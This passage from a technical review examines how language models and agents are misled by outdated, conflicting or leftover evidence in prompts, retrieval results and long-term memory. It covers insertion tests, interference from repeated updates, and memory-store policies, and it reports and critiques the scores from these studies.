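Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several searches. They report F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference answer. The model scored 44.8 with faithful search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misplaced paragraphs. The accuracy drop from faithful results to misplaced paragraphs is 40.1 points. If the model knew little on its own, the search tool could still have been slightly better than nothing despite a drop of that size. The value inversion, which is the score without search results minus the score with misplaced paragraphs, is 17.6 points. Because it is positive, the agent would have done better without search results.

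The no-evidence score has to come from the same set-up as the other scores. Zhang, Wan and colleagues let the agent keep calling the search tool but withheld the evidence. A separate prompt telling the model to answer from memory would have changed the instructions as well as the evidence.

If A_later is the score when correct evidence arrives after the bad, recovery can be expressed as a share of the loss:

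recovery = (A_later − A_bad) / (A_clean − A_bad).

In the version where only the early evidence was misleading, the agent scored 39.1, so its recovery was (39.1 − 4.7) / (44.8 − 4.7), or 86%. This figure overstates recovery because it includes runs in which the early evidence never misled the agent. To isolate recovery, an experimenter would have to record the agent's answer before the correct evidence arrives and count how many wrong answers the agent later corrects.

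None of these measures distinguishes one wrong answer from another. A model that gives the superseded value has probably taken it from the bad evidence, while one that answers "unknown" has not. The stale-selection rate separates them:

stale-selection rate = answers that give the superseded value / all questions.

*StaleBench* (2026) allows for this by checking every answer against both the current value and the superseded ones. In multiple-choice tests, the rate at which a model picks the superseded option needs a baseline, because the model can pick it by chance. Qwen3-1.7B picked it 27% of the time before seeing an obsolete note and 51% of the time after seeing 32 copies, so the notes account for about 24 percentage points.

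The last measure compares answers question by question. Let b be the number of harmful flips, the questions that the model answers correctly without the bad evidence and incorrectly with it, and let c be the number that change in the other direction. With n questions in total,

accuracy drop = (b − c) / n

harmful-flip rate = b / questions answered correctly without the bad evidence.

The denominator of the harmful-flip rate excludes questions the model already got wrong. *ToolGate* (2026) applies the same idea to tool calls by agents that interpret images. In 309 of the 802 calls that an automated annotator could check, the tool was wrong and the agent had been right before the call. The agent then changed to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 calls (13.9%). Dividing by all 802 calls would have given 5.4%, understating how often a wrong tool result changes a correct answer to a wrong one.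 The 13.9% is approximate because two runs of the annotator disagreed on 35% of the cases about whether the result was checkable, whether it was correct, or both.

### The FactConsolidation task

Poikarayil and colleagues built their insertion test on FactConsolidation, a task from the MemoryAgentBench benchmark. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced the task in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, using pairs of statements from the MQuAKE dataset. One statement in each pair is true, and the other is a rewritten version that contradicts it. Hu, Wang and McAuley put the true statement before the rewritten one and joined many pairs into numbered lists of about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. The prompt explains that a higher number means a newer fact. Single-hop questions ask for one fact, such as the country where a sport began. Multi-hop questions require combining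 several facts, for example to find where somebody's spouse died.

The shortest list has 455 statements. According to *MoM* (2026), these cover 239 distinct facts, and later statements overwrite 131 of them.

Before using such a task, an experimenter should check that following its rule gives the answers in its key. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, did this with a program that has no language model and keeps only the newest statement about each fact. It correctly answered all 100 single-hop questions on the shortest list and 80% of the 800 questions overall. When they made the program keep the oldest statement instead, it failed 526 of the 642 questions it had solved, so most of those questions depend on using the update.

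For 67 of the 800 questions, however, the program could not reach the official answer from the newest statements. One of these questions requires the capital of India, which is New Delhi in statement 158 and Grosseto in the later statement 341, yet the official answer uses New Delhi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the whole list, scored 10% on these 67 questions and 85% on the ones the program solved. The 67 are 8% of the questions but account for 30% of the model's errors, some of which may have come from following the instructions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp caution that their classification depends on how their program reads the statements. Most of the 67 are multi-hop, and none belongs to the single-hop set for the shortest list, which Poikarayil and colleagues used.

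### More retrieved text, fewer right answers

In that set, 74 of the 100 questions concern a fact with one obsolete and one current version, and the other 26 involve no conflict. Poikarayil and colleagues first varied how much of the list Qwen2.5-7B received. They ranked the statements by relevance to the question using BM25, a standard keyword search, and gave the model as many of the top statements as fit within a token limit. As the limit rose from 64 to 128, 256 and 512 tokens, accuracy fell from 45% to 40%, 36% and 32%.

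At every limit, the search retrieved the current statement for all 100 questions and the obsolete statement for all 74 conflict questions. Larger limits added unrelated statements, raising the average number from about 4 to 34. Accuracy fell from 26% to 12% on the conflict questions and from 100% to 88% on the others. The result was similar for a longer list of 2,310 statements, where accuracy fell from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512.

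The experiment shows that a model may not use an update even when it is in the context. It can't measure how much harm the obsolete statement did, because that statement was never removed from the context. Comparing the conflict questions with the others doesn't measure this either, because they differ in more than the presence of an old version. The conflict questions all have answers that contradict ordinary knowledge, while Qwen2.5-7B could answer 19 of the other 26 without seeing the list.

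### One obsolete statement among four

The insertion test removed these differences. For each of the 74 conflict questions, Poikarayil and colleagues prepared two contexts of four statements. One contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete statement. The unrelated statements shared no content words with the question, and the average lengths of the two prompts differed by less than one token. The researchers instructed the model to rely only on the numbered statements, even when they contradicted ordinary knowledge, and to treat higher numbers as newer. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most probable next word.

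| Model | Without the obsolete statement | With it | Harmful flips | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) | 41 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) | 9 | 0.0039 |

For example, when asked who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, both models first answered "Thomas Kyd", in line with the current statement. When the obsolete statement appeared, they switched to Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author. The benchmark's scoring classified all 50 harmful flips as stale selections.

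The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which compares paired results. It sets aside the questions with the same outcome in both conditions and looks only at those that changed. If the obsolete statement had no effect, each changed question would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a fair coin. The chance that 41 coins all land on a given side is 0.5^41. Doubling this to allow for either side gives

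p = 2 × 0.5^41 ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻¹³.

For the 9 flips of Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.5^9 ≈ 0.0039. When some questions change in the other direction, the p-value is the total probability of all results at least as lopsided. In the experiment on the amount of retrieved text, the model answered 14 questions correctly only at 64 tokens and one only at 512, so p = 2 × (1 + 15) × 0.5^15 ≈ 0.001.

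These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Both models scored 100% without the obsolete statement, so no question could have changed from wrong to right. Poikarayil and colleagues had also developed the prompt on the same 74 questions, which may have contributed to the perfect score. And the questions all come from one list, so we can't tell how often the effect would appear on others. The size of the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is more persuasive than its p-value. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) used a stricter procedure, fixing its prompts before drawing 100 questions from a FactConsolidation list it had not used before.

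The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the scores. An earlier version encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With that prompt, accuracy was 53% without the obsolete statement and 12% with it. The model answered "UNKNOWN" 34 times without the statement and 38 times with it, while stale selections rose from 0 to 27. The obsolete statement did harm under both prompts, but the percentages depend on the prompt as well as the model.

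Some answers are also scored wrongly because the method only checks whether they contain the expected text. "Goalie" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "goaltender", and "rugby union", an obsolete value, counts as right because it contains "rugby". One reply about the capital of France included both Harare, the current value, and Paris, the obsolete one. A manual check found two such mixed replies from Qwen2.5-7B. Counting both as wrong would change its scores to 73 and 32 out of 74, which makes little difference here but could matter in a test with a smaller effect.

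### What the obsolete statement shares with the prior

The main limitation, which Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge, is that the obsolete values often match ordinary world knowledge. The list first gives Paris as the capital of France and then Harare. A model that answers "Paris" is siding with the older statement and with its own training, and the test cannot separate the two. Without any list, Qwen2.5-7B got none of the 74 conflict questions right. (That baseline used a different prompt.)

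The prior alone can't explain the result, because both models overrode it on all 74 questions when the obsolete statement was absent. But a model might reject "Paris" when nothing in the context supports it, yet answer "Paris" once a single statement supports it. The experiment may therefore overstate the harm from obsolete facts that the prior doesn't support, such as a colleague's old telephone number.

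This test also cannot detect value inversion because of the direction of the mismatch. The model's prior answer to every conflict question is wrong, so the model scores zero without evidence, and bad evidence cannot lower that score.

Poikarayil and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to reverse the order for some of the facts, so that the true statement replaces the false one. If the models then used the update almost every time, their prior would explain much of the original effect. The other is to use unfamiliar subjects. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) does this with texts about invented people, projects and places. *StaleBench* uses real facts but also measures how often models know them without any context, which was 9% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B and 24% for GLM-4.6. Invented subjects test most cleanly whether a model can tell old evidence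 from new, but they don't test how it weighs evidence against its prior, so a full assessment would need both real and invented subjects.

### Stable averages can hide changed answers

Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even if its average accuracy stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made from random letters, in front of questions from four standard benchmarks. The words contained no evidence about anything, so a reliable model should have ignored them. For each question i, they measured Δ_i, the model's accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. They then calculated two figures over all N questions:

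instability = (1/N) Σ |Δ_i|

worst-tail degradation = the average fall in accuracy among the 10% of questions that fell most.

If accuracy rises from 40% to 90% on one question and falls from 90% to 40% on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 50 points.

A model can answer the same question differently on two attempts, so both figures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang therefore collected 20 answers to each question without added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeatedly drew samples from the answers without added text and compared them with one another, treating some as if they had come from the answers with it. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, the observed worst-tail degradation was 30.7 points, of which chance accounted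 for 11.0, leaving 19.7.

The results on MMLU-Pro for five of the eight models, after this correction, were as follows. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
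| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, although its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. Across all the models and benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2. Low figures can also mislead when a model answers few questions correctly. GPT-4.1 looked stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it scored only 3.8% there to begin with.

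These figures come from models that answered without reasoning first, or with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Greater reasoning effort also helped GPT-5.4, though it still did much worse on some questions.

Removing a few fragile questions doesn't avoid the problem. The changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of zero between models, so when one model began to get a question wrong, another was no more likely to do so. The changes were fairly consistent within each model, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its answers, so they were not just noise. GPT-5.4's results tended to change more on questions where it had been uncertain, but its uncertainty did not predict whether they would improve or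 worsen.

In Hu and Ramachandran's control, neutral filler did not lower average accuracy, but it may still have changed some individual answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Some of the harmful flips in any insertion test could therefore come from changing the text at all, rather than from what the new text claims. To measure that share, an experimenter can count the flips that filler causes on the same questions and compare them with the flips that the bad evidence causes. Poikarayil and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had no condition that swapped one unrelated statement for another. Their stale-selection counts partly make up for this, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the obsolete value in all 50 flips.

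## Old values that stay in the prompt after an update

Poikarayil and colleagues inserted one obsolete statement per question, but a monitoring log or a long conversation can contain hundreds of superseded values for the same quantity. Take a short stream of hospital readings:

blood pressure 120; heart rate 88; blood pressure 128; heart rate 91; blood pressure 125.

Suppose a prompt lists blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125, in that order. If a model is asked for the current reading and answers 120 or 128, earlier material has interfered with its retrieval of later material, which psychologists call proactive interference. If it is asked for the first reading and answers 128 or 125, later material has interfered with its retrieval of earlier material, which is called retroactive interference. Both terms come from research on human memory, where an item may have faded by the time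 a person needs it. A model still has every reading in its prompt and only has to pick the right one.

### Hundreds of updates to the same keys

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models streams of this kind with 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values, drawn at random from a list of words for that category. The researchers shuffled the updates so that no key appeared twice in a row, then asked for the latest value of every key. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok available by May 2025.

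Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled, so going from 5 updates to 10 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Wang and Sun call this a log-linear decline. The largest models declined most slowly. Models in the next size class started with perfect scores, but all except one had fallen to 0% by 400 updates.

Wang and Sun say the final values come just before the question, but shuffling makes this only roughly true. If the shuffle is uniform, about 45 other pairs follow a key's last value on average, and a model has to look back about 200 pairs to find the last value of every key. With 400 updates per key, the stream has 18,400 pairs, so the answers are all in roughly the last 1% of it. However, that stretch also contains several outdated values for a typical key.

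With few updates, models that answered wrongly usually gave a value from just before the correct one. As updates accumulated, they gave values from much further back, and at the highest update counts they increasingly produced words that had never appeared in the stream.

Telling the models to ignore the old values helped little. Wang and Sun inserted a line late in the stream telling the model to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. In another version, the model first had to state where in the stream the answers would be. Models correctly identified the end of the stream but were no more accurate afterwards.

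A fake exchange worked much better. The researchers interrupted the stream with a question about the current values, a reply they had written for the assistant, and a user message that presented the remaining updates as a new task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it had on 30 to 45 without it, though accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. The reset also encourages a model to ignore everything before it, which would be a problem if a later question were about the patient's history.

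### Asking for the first value instead of the last

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar task to compare the two kinds of interference. They tested 39 models on streams with 3 to 300 values for each of 46 categories. For the same stream, they asked for either the first or the latest value of each category.

When asked for the first value, models averaged 94% accuracy with 3 values per category, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. When asked for the latest value, their average accuracy fell from 94% to 3%. Each model's overall score was the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale and a maximum score of about 188. Every model scored higher on first values than on latest ones. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, losing the older association more often.

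The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 on first values and 22 on latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Large language models therefore do not inevitably fail to retrieve the latest value, at least on this task and with up to 300 values.

The difference between the scores for first and latest values may also partly reflect how easy the answers are to find. The stream opens with one pair for each category, so a model can find all 46 first values by copying the opening block. The latest values are scattered among superseded ones near the end. Ending the stream with one pair per category as well would remove this imbalance.

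Accuracy on the latest values was both low and unstable. With 200 or more values per category, a model might score above 85% on one stream and below 5% on another of the same kind. If a model had an independent 50% chance of getting each of the 46 answers right, its scores would usually fall between about 35% and 65%. Scores near both extremes mean that the answers within a stream tend to be right or wrong together. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either the early or the recent part of the stream. A model that starts copying from the wrong place and continues from there would produce the same pattern.

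### Where the two studies differ

Both studies found a log-linear decline in accuracy on latest values, and neither found that a longer context window helped. In both, step-by-step reasoning did little for the latest values. Wang and Sun found an improvement in only one of four pairs of models, and o1, which ranked first on first values, ranked 35th on latest ones. (Wang and Sun could test the reasoning versions only up to about 100 updates, because longer tasks exhausted their output limits.)

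Two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Wang and Sun tested 30 open models and found that larger ones resisted proactive interference better, although size and context length together explained only 26% of the variation. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in scores on first values but only 6% on latest values, which was not statistically significant. Chattaraj and Raj attribute part of the disagreement to having tested more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

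The size figures are another likely reason. Wang and Sun left out closed models because their sizes are uncertain. Chattaraj and Raj used an estimate of 2.5 trillion parameters for each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, although these models scored 99, 109 and 21 on latest values. Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. GPT-5 and o1 both scored 186.4 on first values, even though with 300 values GPT-5 was 38% accurate and o1 was 100% accurate. By linear interpolation between the test points, GPT-5's score could not exceed about 182. The conclusion that size helps with old values but not new ones is therefore tentative.

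The studies also disagree about invented answers. Wang and Sun report that these become common at high levels of interference, but Chattaraj and Raj found that only 0.2% of errors on latest values were words absent from the stream. Of those errors, 56% were other values from the same category, and most of the rest were failures to give any value.

### Outdated passages beside current ones

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation with passages from Wikipedia. They compared monthly snapshots from June to November 2024, identified sentences whose facts had changed, and used a language model to write questions about them. Each question has a current answer, an outdated answer and a passage supporting each. The prompt included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information.

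In one comparison, the models received the current passage with six distracting passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. In another, an outdated passage replaced one of the six. The figures below are percentages of answers. In the remaining cases, the model said it was unsure or did not know.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
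|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6 | 79.8 | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 70.0 | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9 | 54.3 | 4.6 | 20.9 |

One outdated passage among seven roughly tripled or quadrupled the rate of wrong answers, even though the dates in the prompt showed which passage was newer. By contrast, increasing the number of distracting passages from two to six changed the larger Llama model's accuracy by less than half a point. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated text on the web is more varied and that its harm may differ.

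Ouyang and colleagues also ran the whole system with a search engine and grouped the results by what the search retrieved. When it retrieved an outdated passage without the current one, the models often gave confident wrong answers. When it retrieved neither, they were more likely to abstain. Outdated passages alone were therefore worse than no useful passages, an example of value inversion.

This inversion depends on the scoring. Ouyang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model without evidence answers 10 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 90, but answers those 90 wrongly when given outdated passages. Its accuracy is 10% in both cases, but its score falls from 10 to −80. That penalty makes sense if a wrong answer is worse for the user than no answer. Like the comparison in *MemSyco-Bench*, this one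 is also weaker because its groups contain different questions.

Discounting older pages did not solve the problem in the search engine either. Without the discount, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. The discount reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

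The models could sometimes identify an outdated passage and still give a wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each passage was current. When the larger Llama model judged both passages correctly, 4% of its answers were wrong, compared with 73% when it misjudged both. When it judged only the outdated passage correctly, 36% were wrong. These are correlations, and for some questions it may have been harder both to date the passages and to answer correctly.

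### Contradictions that no date can settle

A prompt can contain contradictory statements with nothing to show which is newer. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) inserted three incompatible statements into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. The statements might name Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country. A careful reader would report the disagreement, since the text gives no grounds for choosing one.

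Ten models, eight of them open, gave a single name in 83% of their answers on average, mentioned more than one name in 14%, and expressed uncertainty or declined to answer in 3%. Two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did better in a preliminary run with 50 documents, where they consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling did not test those two further, so their main results describe smaller and older systems.

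In a later talk, Kurfali (2026) calls this failure "conflict blindness" and distinguishes it from hallucination. A hallucinated answer has no support in the context, but one of three statements supports "Fyrundell". A program that checks whether some passage supports each answer would therefore approve it, as it would most stale selections.

The wording of the prompt partly explains why models don't report contradictions. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures in documents of about 1,000 and 25,000 words, with a prompt that asked for only the full name. Without this restriction, the models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority.

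Kurfalı and Östling found that all eight open models were more likely to choose a statement when it was repeated. In their baseline layout, showing a statement five times instead of once multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, 8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 63 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is a problem for updates, because an old fact has usually had longer to spread. If five retrieved pages repeat the old fact and one corrects it, a model with this tendency will often choose the old fact, even if all five pages copied it from the same source.

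### Is the prompt just too long?

Each added update lengthens the prompt, so length could explain the whole decline. Wang and Sun tested this by keeping the stream the same size and changing how many keys they asked about. All 46 keys still received either 125 or 350 values. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked for two keys and scored below 5% when asked for all 46, so length alone did not prevent it from finding the latest values. HoH supports the same conclusion in natural text by replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one, as does Hu and Ramachandran's control with neutral filler.

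Wang and Sun's experiment does not show that old values alone cause the failure, though. Llama 4 Maverick almost always answered correctly when it had two keys to report, even with at least 124 superseded values for each. The decisive difference was having to give 46 answers at once, which would be harder even in a stream without updates. A control with 46 keys, one value per key, and filler to match the length would show how much harder it is.

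Wang and Sun propose that old values, additional keys and longer values all use up a single limited capacity, similar to human working memory. They support this with an experiment in which they made each value longer by joining several words together. With 20 updates per key, every model fell below 40% accuracy when values were ten words long. The shared capacity is still conjecture, because a longer value also gives a model more to copy. A model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get only 35% of ten-word values completely right, even without a shared capacity.

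### Can attention ignore what it cannot delete?

Another explanation starts from the way a transformer stores its context. For each token it has read, the model keeps a pair of vectors in a cache. When it produces the next word, it gives each stored item i a relevance score s_i and a weight

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The attention weights sum to 1, and none is zero. Xie (2026) argues in *Learning to Forget* that old values therefore keep taking weight from the current one and eventually outweigh it. If all n values for a key had the same score, the current one would receive a weight of 1/n, which Xie takes as the chance of retrieving it.

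The measured accuracies do not fit this formula. It predicts 33% accuracy with three values, but the models in Chattaraj and Raj's study averaged 94%. Xie also presents 1/n as the log-linear decline that Wang and Sun found, but 1/n gives a straight line only if one takes the logarithm of both n and the accuracy. Wang and Sun did not take the logarithm of the accuracy.

A modified version comes closer. It gives the current value a fixed advantage, so that exp(s) is a times as large for it as for each old value. The current value's weight is then a / (a + n − 1). With a = 31, this is 94% for three values and 9% for 300, compared with the observed 3%. A limited preference for the current value could thus produce a large decline. But this account doesn't easily explain Llama 4 Maverick's results. To give the current value 95% of the weight against 124 old ones, the advantage would have to be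 more than 2,300, and the formula doesn't explain why accuracy should then collapse when the question covers more keys. None of these studies measured the scores inside a large model.

A model that cannot delete an item from its prompt may still be able to ignore it, since the weight it gives the item can be vanishingly small. Dudley and colleagues' construction shows that a transformer can subtract the influence of examples from before a change. Wang and Sun's fake exchange is also experimental evidence, because it improved accuracy while leaving every old value in the prompt.

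Xie tried to test the explanation by adding a component that detects superseded items and reduces their scores. A 793,000-parameter model with this component retrieved the current value 99.5% of the time after five updates, compared with 3.5% for an unmodified model. The improvement may have come from the different training rather than the component, because the unmodified model had barely learned the task. It scored only 8% even when there was a single value and nothing to interfere with it. The modified model's accuracy also fell to 16.5% at 30 updates.

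Xie suggests that small weights on 29 old items might together have overwhelmed the current one. But with the settings given, the component multiplies the weight of a correctly detected old item by about one ten-billionth relative to the rest, so 29 of them would hardly matter. Xie's other explanation, a failure to detect the old items, is more plausible. The experiment weakly supports the idea that reducing the weight of old entries helps, but it does not identify the cause of errors in large models.

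### Do models favour what comes first?

Chattaraj and Raj attribute their results to a primacy bias. In most language models, later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so early tokens have more opportunities to influence the rest. Chattaraj and Raj present this as an after-the-fact explanation and did not examine attention in any of their models. The opening block of first values also gives those answers an advantage unrelated to such a bias.

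Experiments that change only the order of passages provide better evidence, and their results vary by model. Ouyang and colleagues supplied just the current and the outdated passage and scored models on a scale from −100 to 100. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the current passage first, scoring 84 compared with 61 when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the current passage last, scoring 62 compared with 8 when it came first.

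Kurfalı and Östling found that the effect of position also varies within a single model. When three statements were placed together at the beginning of a document, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing the third were about 0.12 times its odds of choosing the first. When the statements were spaced out near the end, the ratio was about 14. The researchers report a consistent bias towards recent statements in their abstract, but their detailed results show no general one. Position therefore has a causal effect on which value a model chooses, but a primacy bias common to all transformers remains conjecture.

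### Is the old value simply more familiar?

The obsolete values in Poikarayil and colleagues' test often matched what the models had learned in training. The same may be true in HoH, because the models could have learned some of the outdated answers before Wikipedia changed.

Interference does not require familiarity, however. In the key-value streams, the experimenters drew old and new values at random from the same lists, so the old values were no more familiar on average, yet models still chose them. Kurfalı and Östling's models also preferred some names over others, even though they could not have learned the names as facts. When the question was about geography, Llama 3.1 8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were only 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth. The form of a word can therefore bias a model's choice even when the model knows nothing about the subject.

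None of these studies ran the reversed-order test that Poikarayil and colleagues suggest, so it is still unclear whether familiarity adds to the interference in ordinary documents.

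## Agent memories that are no longer true

In the tests so far, the prompt usually contained both the old and the new version of a fact. An agent with long-term memory receives only part of what it has been told. A separate program selects what to store from each conversation and which stored items to add to the context later, so an outdated fact can reach the model without the update that replaced it.

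### From a remark to an answer

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that they bike to work every day. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The user might then ask for a plan for the week's commute.

The trouble can start when the program writes the second memory. The remark about the leg doesn't mention cycling, so the program may store it without connecting it to the old record, "commutes by bike", which stays unchanged. When the user asks about commuting, a similarity search tends to rank the bike record above the injury because it more closely resembles the question. Even if the model receives both records, it still has to infer that a person with a broken leg won't be cycling.

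Chao and colleagues measured how often LightMem, a published memory system, failed at these points. For each new piece of evidence, LightMem retrieved the three most closely related stored entries. These included the outdated memory 60.5% of the time, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update. The researchers then asked directly whether the old fact still held. The top 20 search results included the new evidence for 77.5% of these questions, but the old evidence came first for 88.2% and the new for only 5.2%. Even when the new evidence was among the results, 56.1% of the answers were wrong.

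### A search that cannot tell old from new

*StaleBench* isolates the retrieval step, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as who employed a person or coached a team. A store might contain a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team names Sagan but neither team, so it resembles both statements about equally. The statements contain no dates. The program stores the year of each one separately, and the benchmark uses Wikidata to determine which version is current.

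On the 468 facts reserved for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions, and keyword search for 59.2%. Most of these facts had only two versions, so picking one at random would have done about as well.

A simple remedy is to have a program compare the dates of the two most similar statements and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. It works less well for facts that change often, because both statements may be outdated. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53.3%.

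Reranking also leaves the old version in the results. For 97.4% of questions, the top five contained both the current version and a superseded one, the same share as before reranking. *StaleBench* calls this share contamination@5. A low value isn't always good, since five results that contained only the outdated version would count as uncontaminated. Interpreting it therefore also requires the share of questions for which the current version is in the top five.

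### Two policies with the same first result

*StaleBench* tests whether leftover versions of a fact do harm by comparing two policies that always return the same first result. Both match the name in the question against a list of subjects and put the newest statement about that subject first. One policy keeps every version of each fact, while the other overwrites the old version when a new one arrives, so none of its other four results are old versions. Two language models then answer the questions from the top five results, without seeing any dates. All figures are percentages.

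| Policy | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Similarity search, reranked by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| Name matching, all versions kept | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 |
| Name matching, old versions overwritten | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 |

The last two policies returned the same first result for all 468 questions, so the differences of 65.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 29.5 points for GLM-4.6 must come from the other four results. A measure based only on the first result would rate the two policies as equal. Checking whether the current version appears anywhere in the top five would favour the worse policy, because a store that never deletes anything can't lose the current version.

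Reranking made Qwen2.5-14B less accurate than plain similarity search, even though it doubled how often the first result was correct. The order of the results explains much of this. Reranking lowered accuracy by 22.9 points, but raised it by 13.9 when the same results appeared in reverse order. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that a smaller Qwen2.5 model did much better when the up-to-date passage came last. Putting the best result first, as search engines do, can therefore make some models less accurate.

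Adding the year to each statement in the prompt almost eliminated the difference between keeping all versions in the store and overwriting old ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3% under both policies, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% when the store kept all versions and 97.2% when it overwrote old ones. But in Ouyang and colleagues' tests, models often used outdated passages even though the prompt gave the dates. The statements in *StaleBench* are single sentences built from templates, which may make it easier to connect each value with its date.

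### Recognising two statements of the same fact

A program can overwrite an old memory only if it detects that the new one describes the same fact. If it misses the match, both versions stay in the store. If it wrongly matches memories of two different facts, it may delete one that is still true.

When every statement uses the subject's full name, searching for that name works almost perfectly. But people tend to give someone's full name once and then use a shorter form, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard. *StaleBench* reproduces this by shortening names after the first statement about each fact, while the questions keep the full name. In the hardest version, 472 of the 995 statements lack the full name. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the current version of the fact came first.

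| How the program recognises the same fact | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity above a set threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Approximate spelling match | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| List of names with all their short forms | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Approximate spelling match, also applied to the question | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| Correct answer supplied for every match | 97.9 | 82.7 |

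Better matching alone can't recover the whole loss. The program in the last row always correctly identified which statements described the same fact, but it still dropped to 82.7% because the similarity search often failed to connect the full name in the question with a record that used the short form. Matching the name in the question to the stored subjects avoids that search, so approximate spelling matching improved from 71.4% to 83.1% when the program applied it to questions as well as to new memories.

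These results are optimistic because the program matched names against a list of exactly the 468 subjects in the questions. With a list of 2,995 names, matching by spelling scored 28.6 points below perfect matching, compared with 11.3 points below with the shorter list. The main test also has no pronouns or nicknames, which are common in conversation.

### Updates that nobody states

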